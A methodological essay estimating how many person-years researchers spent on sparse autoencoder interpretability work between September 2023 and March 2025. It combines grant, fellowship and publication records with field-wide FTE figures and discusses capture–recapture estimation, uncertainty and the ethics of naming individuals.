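The totals are good enough for an order of magnitude. McAleese's figure, the same figure adjusted for a possible undercount, and the projections to 2026 all put technical safety research between several hundred and the low thousands of FTEs. That range is enough to show that some claims are almost certainly wrong, such as a claim that 2,000 people worked full time on SAEs in 2025.

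Headcounts also show that the field has clearly grown since 2022, probably by 15% to 40% a year, but the data can't show whether growth sped up or slowed down from year to year. The field-wide total is also a poor guide to effort on any single method. Google DeepMind cut back its SAE research in March 2025, while McAleese's total for the field was still rising.

Estimates of each method's share are much less reliable. Interpretability makes up 20% of McAleese's total, but this would fall to 14% if Anthropic's 40 researchers were moved to another category, or rise to 25% if Google DeepMind's 30 were added. Based on the review's own sums, interpretability is about a third of all the work if iterative alignment is excluded, and about a quarter if it is included.

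The choice of total matters even more for sparse coding. Dividing the review's 50 to 100 FTEs by McAleese's 604 gives an estimated 8% to 17% of technical safety researchers, while dividing by the review's own totals gives 3% to 4%. The higher estimate mixes two definitions of the field. The lower one uses a single definition, but it is accurate only if duplication is as common in sparse coding as in the other agendas, which nobody has checked.

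A random sample would give a better estimate of the share than either calculation. Someone could draw 100 researchers at random from the team pages of McAleese's organisations and read what each had published in the past year. If eight of them had worked mainly on SAEs, the estimated share would be 8%, give or take about five percentage points. The sample would still miss independent researchers and most academics, but the share and the headcount of 604 would cover the same people.

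## Combining the records to estimate person-years on sparse autoencoders

No single record shows how much time people spent on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) before the doubts about them became widespread, but several records together allow a rough estimate. This estimate covers the 18 months from mid-September 2023 to mid-March 2025. The period starts shortly before *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared and ends in the month when Google DeepMind announced its cutback.

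Because the count starts so close to the first well-known papers, it leaves out most of the work behind them. This is appropriate for estimating the effort that followed those papers, but estimating all the effort since the method was invented would require an earlier start date.

A month counts as SAE work here if the person spent it training or testing SAEs, writing software for them, or running a study that relied mainly on their features. Transcoders and other close relatives count too, because the field-wide figure for "sparse coding" includes them and the two estimates have to cover the same work. General tools such as TransformerLens don't count, and neither does occasionally looking at features during other research. Sun and Jiang's MATS project meets the definition but is excluded because it began in June 2025, three months after the cutoff.

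### One row for each person and period

The non-random sample consists of 13 people from grant records, fellowship pages and author lists. Their records show how different kinds of evidence fit together, but most of them are better known than the average SAE researcher.

Several rows need two records to make sense. For example, Open Philanthropy's grant for Sam Marks gives a start date but not his method, which is described in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a paper he wrote with five colleagues. According to Anthropic's April 2024 summary, they trained separate SAEs on three kinds of activation in a small language model and used the features to trace how the model performs language tasks.

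Hoagy Cunningham gets two rows because his work appears in two kinds of record. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) paid for his early SAE work, and he later co-wrote part of Anthropic's April 2024 update as a member of its interpretability team. The second row starts in March 2024, which is an approximate date.

Some grants paid for computing and little or no labour. In *Train great open-source sparse autoencoders*, McGrath asked Manifund's donors for $10,000 to find the best way of training SAEs and raised $4,025, all of it for computing. He was living on his own money, though Neel Nanda, who gave $4,000, offered to pay him a salary as well if he wanted one. Dividing the grant by an annual salary of $80,000 would give 0.6 person-months, but McGrath could have worked unpaid for much longer. Thaman's grant did include pay, but the donor described it as a very low minimum salary, so the amount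 isn't a reliable guide to the months worked either.

The evidence for company researchers is a series of publications. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which describes a 16-million-feature SAE trained on GPT-4, identifies a primary contributor and several core contributors. From this paper, the table includes only Leo Gao, the corresponding author, because giving every author the same share would ignore those distinctions.

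Each share in the table is a fraction of full-time work over the stated period. The shares are assumptions, not findings about how each person spent their time.

| Person | Period | Months | Main record | Low share | High share | Person-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logan Smith | First SAE stipend, start uncertain | 6 | LTFF grant | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.0–6.0 |
| Logan Smith | Second SAE stipend, from about September 2024 | 6 | LTFF grant | 0.75 | 1.00 | 4.5–6.0 |
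| Hoagy Cunningham | September 2023 to March 2024 | 6 | LTFF grant | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.5–6.0 |
| Hoagy Cunningham | March 2024 to March 2025 | 12 | Anthropic update | 0.25 | 1.00 | 3.0–12.0 |
| Joseph Bloom | Late 2023 | 2 | Manifund grant | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.5–2.0 |
| Joseph Bloom | January to July 2024 | 6 | MATS fellowship | 0.75 | 1.00 | 4.5–6.0 |
| Joseph Bloom | July 2024 to March 2025 | 8 | SAELens code | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.8–6.0 |
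| Sam Marks | September 2023 to September 2024 | 12 | Open Philanthropy grant, paper | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3.0–9.0 |
| Kunvar Thaman | Length assumed | 6 | Manifund grant | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5–4.5 |
| Tom McGrath | From spring 2024, length assumed | 6 | Manifund grant | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.6–4.5 |
| Subhash Kantamneni | Up to early 2025, length assumed | 4 | Paper | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.0–4.0 |
| Joshua Engels | Up to early 2025, length assumed | 4 | Paper, MATS page | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.0–4.0 |
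| Adam Karvonen | Length assumed | 12 | Papers, MATS pages | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3.0–9.0 |
| Lewis Smith | Whole window | 18 | Google DeepMind post | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4.5–18.0 |
| Senthooran Rajamanoharan | Whole window | 18 | Google DeepMind post | 0.50 | 1.00 | 9.0–18.0 |
| Leo Gao | Whole window | 18 | OpenAI paper | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4.5–18.0 |
| Adly Templeton | Whole window | 18 | Anthropic papers | 0.50 | 1.00 | 9.0–18.0 |
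| Total for 13 people | | 162 | | | | 57.9–151.0 |

The 13 people put in between 58 and 151 person-months, or 4.8 to 12.6 person-years. Five rows, the last four and Cunningham's second, describe work at companies. They contribute 30 person-months to the low total and 84 to the high one, more than half of each. They account for 54 person-months of the 93-person-month difference between the totals, because no public record shows how company staff divided their time. Logan Smith's two stipends add only 4.5 person-months to that difference, because their lengths and subjects are on record.

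The full range, from the sum of the low shares to the sum of the high ones, is safer than a narrower one because the company rows are likely to be wrong in the same direction. If interpretability researchers at companies typically spend half their time on other things, for example, all five high figures are too high. If the errors in the rows were independent, many would cancel out, and the total would probably lie within about 14 person-months of the midpoint, 104.

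### Matching the same person across records

Joseph Bloom appears in three records for spring 2024. He was in the extension phase of MATS, he was building SAELens, and McGrath's application lists him as a collaborator. The application must date from the same spring or soon after, because Nanda, commenting on it, mentions Anthropic's April update and describes Bloom as currently in the extension.

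The extension lasted 16 weeks, or 3.7 months. Counting Bloom as full-time in each of the three records would give 11.1 person-months for that period. A fourth record would inflate the total further, since Bloom also had funding for Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE features, according to the application. The table uses the fellowship's dates, which are the firmest available, and treats the other records as evidence of what he did during those months.

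Merging records by name alone would create new errors. Logan Smith held LTFF stipends, while Lewis Smith is the first author of Google DeepMind's post about its cutback. A program that reduced both names to "L. Smith" would merge two people who worked on the same method in the same years. Name matching could just as easily count one person as two, because Marks is "Sam" in his grant and "Samuel" in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the previous edition of Arb Research's annual map. That edition names ten researchers on sparse coding and then adds "Decode", which should not be counted as a person because it is the organisation behind SAELens.

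A second matching fact, such as a mentor, co-author, employer or project title, prevents most of these errors. Grant amounts are a poor choice because they can repeat. Logan Smith received two $40,000 stipends, which Longterm Wiki confused. Titles can also cause errors when one project has several outputs. The 2024 edition lists both *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, which is OpenAI's announcement, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which is its paper about the same work.

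The rows need dates before anyone merges them. Logan Smith had two years of continuous LTFF support by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote their report, and his first SAE stipend may fall within that period. Adding those 24 months to the two titled stipends could therefore count six months twice. The table leaves out the rest of the period, partly because some of it predates September 2023 and partly because at least one stipend was officially for something else.

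### Estimating how many people are missing

Thirteen people are obviously not everyone. Capture–recapture, a technique biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, also works on lists of names. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch is roughly the first batch's share of the whole population.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that grant and fellowship records contain 40 SAE researchers, author lists contain 120, and 24 names are on both. Of the 40 people on the first list, 24 (60%) are also on the second. If the author lists contain 60% of those 40, they presumably contain about 60% of everyone, so the total is 120 / 0.6 = 200. In general:

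total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 120 / 24 = 200

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of shared names. Together the lists contain 136 different people, so the estimate implies that 64 are on neither.

The estimate is sensitive to matching errors. If a program missed four of the 24 shared names because of nicknames, m would be 20 and the estimate would rise to 240. Four false matches would raise m to 28 and lower the estimate to 171. Even with perfect matching, chance could move the estimate by about 40 in either direction.

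A more serious difficulty is that the formula assumes that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other, which isn't true of SAE researchers. A fellowship gives people a mentor who helps them publish, and funders favour applicants who already have papers. Well-connected people therefore tend to be on both lists while others are on neither. This makes the overlap, m, larger than it would be if the lists were independent, and since m is in the denominator, the estimate comes out too low.

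Another invented example shows by how much. There are 300 researchers, 100 of them well connected and 200 not.

| Group | True number | On list 1 | On list 2 | Expected on both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well connected | 100 | 30 | 80 | 24 | 100 |
| Others | 200 | 10 | 40 | 2 | 200 |
| Everyone together | 300 | 40 | 120 | 26 | 185 |

The combined lists are as long as before, but the formula's estimate is now 115 short of the true total of 300 people. Estimating each group separately and adding the results recovers the true total. In practice, the groups could be company staff, academics and independent researchers. But the second group's estimate depends on an overlap of two people, so missing one match would double that estimate.

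The formula can also greatly overestimate the total. People who join a company stop needing stipends, so a list of grantees and a list of company staff from the same month would share hardly any names, which would inflate the estimate. The method cannot account for anyone who had no chance of being on either list, such as a company engineer who trained SAEs but never appeared on a paper.

Real lists of SAE researchers are still too short for the technique to give a reliable estimate. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists ten people, and Arb Research listed nine under the same heading in 2025. Only Leo Gao is on both lists, so the estimate is 10 × 9 / 1 = 90 researchers. One more shared name would cut that to 45. People who joined or left SAE research between the two years also reduce the overlap and inflate the estimate. The 13 people in the table include three from the 2024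 list, which gives 13 × 10 / 3 ≈ 43, but that is probably too low because both sources favour prominent researchers.

A serious attempt would first merge the bylines of every SAE paper from the window, then compare the list with all grants and fellowships from the same months. This would probably take a few days and would replace the estimate's weakest headcount.

### A total built up from people

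Until someone does that, the number of people is a guess. The 2024 edition lists 16 papers and posts on sparse coding, plus the company Goodfire. If each paper or post had six authors, as *Sparse Feature Circuits* does, there would be 96 names, counting repeats. But the list is a selection, and work on many of the 44 outputs in the 2025 edition must have begun before March 2025. An estimate of 140 people seems reasonable, with a plausible range of 100 to 200.

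The 13 people in the table were active for an average of 12.5 months each. Most SAE researchers were probably active for less time, since a typical contributor may have written one paper or completed one fellowship. The 2023 edition of the review put EleutherAI's interpretability group at about 12 full-time equivalents (FTEs) plus some 50 part-time volunteers. If volunteers like these worked on SAEs, they would add far more to the headcount than to the hours. An average of eight months per person allows for such volunteers.

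The remaining input is the share of those months that people spent on SAEs. Across the whole table the low shares average 36% and the high ones 93%. Half is a fair starting point for a wider group with more occasional contributors. The estimate is then:

140 people × 8 months × 0.5 = 560 person-months ≈ 47 person-years

Each input could be too high or too low by some factor. The number of people may be off by a factor of 1.4, the length of involvement by 1.5 and the share of time by 2. Multiplying these gives 4.2, but the answer would be that far off only if all three inputs were wrong by the full amount in the same direction. When the errors are independent, they combine through their logarithms:

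combined factor = exp √((ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.4)² + (ln 2)²) = exp √(0.164 + 0.113 + 0.480) ≈ 2.4

Dividing and multiplying 47 by 2.4 gives a range of roughly 20 to 110 person-years. The range depends on the three factors, which are judgements, and the true figure could fall outside it.

Because the errors are squared when they are combined, the largest one has the most effect on the total. Knowing the exact number of people would reduce the combined uncertainty only from a factor of 2.4 to 2.2. Narrowing the uncertainty in the share of time spent on SAEs from a factor of 2 to 1.5 would reduce it to 1.9. A rough answer from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI about how much of their interpretability work concerned SAEs would therefore improve the estimate more than a perfect list of authors.

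We also assume that errors in the number of people and in their share of time are independent. A loose definition of SAE work can break this assumption. It adds people who used SAEs once and raises the share of time credited to everyone else, so both errors push the total upwards. Settling the definition before filling in the table prevents some of this.

### A total taken from field-wide figures

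The top-down estimate takes much less work. Arb Research's 2025 review puts sparse coding at 50 to 100 FTEs, and 18 months is a year and a half:

50 × 1.5 = 75 person-years

100 × 1.5 = 150 person-years

But that review covers the year from 30 November 2024, so it overlaps with only the last three and a half months of the window. The 2024 edition describes the research line in almost the same words and gives it 10 to 50 FTEs, which would be 15 to 75 person-years over all 18 months. Using each edition for the part of the window it covers gives a better estimate.

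| Part of the window | Length in months | FTEs | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 2023 to November 2024 | 14.5 | 10–50 | 12–60 |
| December 2024 to mid-March 2025 | 3.5 | 50–100 | 15–29 |
| Whole window | 18 | | 27–90 |

The low end of the reviewers' range rose fivefold between the two editions. Growth is an unlikely explanation, since Google DeepMind was reducing its SAE research. The reviewers spent only about an hour on each entry in 2024, so their more thorough search in 2025 probably explains much of the rise. If so, the 2024 range was already too low when they published it, and the true figure for the first 14.5 months lies towards the upper end of that range.

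In April 2024, partway through the window, Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability anywhere, 17 of them on its own team. Fifty people working for 18 months amount to 75 person-years, which gives a rough ceiling. Even the bottom of the 75–150 range would require all of them to have worked only on SAEs for the whole period. They didn't, since dictionary learning was only one of Anthropic's three main interpretability groups, alongside attention and circuits.

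This ceiling is also uncertain. Anthropic hired ten people for the team in 2023 and planned to keep expanding it, so 50 positions may have been too few by the end of the window. Students and fellows may not hold "positions". The 2023 edition of the review had guessed about 80 FTEs for ambitious mechanistic interpretability a few months earlier, and marked the figure with a question mark. That would allow up to 120 person-years, but again only if everyone worked on SAEs.

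The midpoint of such a range can be a poor estimate. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* put Alex Altair's small research group at 1 to 10 FTEs. In a comment on the review, Altair corrected this to 2, averaged over the year, which is well below the midpoint of 5.5. One correction proves little about the other entries, but a range that wide mostly reflects the reviewers' uncertainty.

### Correcting for an undercount

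Stephen McAleese's count of 604 technical safety researchers may well miss a third to a half of the field. Multiplying the SAE figure by 1.5 or 2 to correct for a similar undercount works only if the reviewers missed SAE researchers at the same rate as McAleese missed safety researchers overall.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has 1,200 researchers and a count finds 600 of them, so the correction factor is 2. Suppose also that 100 of the 1,200 work on SAEs. The table shows what happens when a separate SAE count finds different numbers of these 100.

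| SAE researchers found | Share found | After doubling | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 180 | 100 |
| 50 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 30% | 60 | 100 |

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a fashionable method, and papers on them have "sparse autoencoder" in the title, so reviewers could easily find 90% of the people working on them. Doubling the count would then give nearly twice the true number. But if most of the work took place inside companies, reviewers might find only 30% of the people, and doubling would give too low a number. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured either.

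Another reason not to adjust the 50 to 100 FTEs is that the review already covers academics whose universities are missing from McAleese's list. Scaling the figure up to include them would count them twice.

Correcting for the people McAleese missed makes more sense when the SAE figure was calculated as a share of his total of 604. Even then, the correction is accurate only if those people, many of them academics, are as likely to work on SAEs as the people he found, and there is no obvious reason why they would be.

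### How far the two estimates agree

The bottom-up estimate is 47 person-years, with a range of 20 to 110. The top-down estimate ranges from 27 to 90 person-years, with a geometric mean of 49. Their agreement is weak confirmation because the guess of 140 people relies on the same lists of papers that the reviewers compiled. A paper missing from those lists is likely to be missing from both estimates.

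The records rule out the extremes. Three person-years is too low, since the 13 people in the table did at least 4.8 between them, even using the low estimate of each person's share. Three hundred would need 200 people working full time for 18 months, which is four times the number of mechanistic interpretability positions that Anthropic could count in April 2024. The most likely total is several tens of person-years.

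A different definition would noticeably change that estimate. Leaving out transcoders and studies that only use ready-made SAEs might remove a quarter or a half of the work. Starting the window a year earlier would add the research behind *Towards Monosemanticity* and much of the research by Cunningham and Logan Smith. Either choice could change the estimate by more than the gap between the two midpoints.

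### Naming people in a count of effort

The table includes Kantamneni, Engels and Lewis Smith, who did much to expose the weaknesses of SAEs. Under the definition, their months count as effort on SAEs, just like the months Bloom spent building SAELens. A heading such as "SAE researchers" would hide that difference. Because the method has lost some of its standing, a careless reader could also take the table as a list of people who wasted their time.

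Hindsight also makes the comparison unfair. The people who took up SAEs in 2023 didn't have the 2025 results, and somebody had to do the work before anyone could test it properly. Person-months measure only time spent, so they can't be used to assess the researchers' judgement or the quality of their work.

People disagreed about the value of this work even when the method was most popular. Zhang and colleagues praised the SAE research of the fund's independent grantees together with Anthropic's. Before publication, a senior figure in technical AI safety objected strongly that the two weren't of similar value, because Anthropic's paper gave other researchers enough evidence to build on and the independent paper did not. Zhang found the argument plausible but not fully convincing, and he printed it under the grant to Logan Smith without naming the objector.

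A guessed time share of 0.25 next to the name of someone on a stipend could look like an accusation that they spent three quarters of their funding on something else, when it means only that the records are thin. Anyone who publishes such a count should first show each person their row and correct any facts they dispute. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) describes a similar practice, in which the fund shows its payout reports to grantees before publishing them. Asking people would also improve the estimate, because they know their own hours.

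Matching records can also expose people who asked for privacy. If a paper appears a few months after an anonymous grant on the same subject, and only one of its authors has no other known income, the match reveals who received the grant. It is better to leave such a grant unmatched and keep the funder's promise of anonymity, since one six-month stipend adds at most half a person-year of double counting, about 1% of the bottom-up total.

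Some researchers won't appear in any grant list, because the Long-Term Future Fund can refer applicants to private donors, whose grants need no public report, when public reporting is an obstacle. These researchers may still be named as authors on their papers.

For most purposes, the published version can leave out names and give totals for groups, while the person who made the count keeps the detailed rows for checking. In this sample, company staff would have 30 to 84 person-months and everyone else 28 to 67. Each group needs to contain several people, because a separate line for OpenAI, for example, would cover only Leo Gao, and anyone familiar with the field would recognise him.
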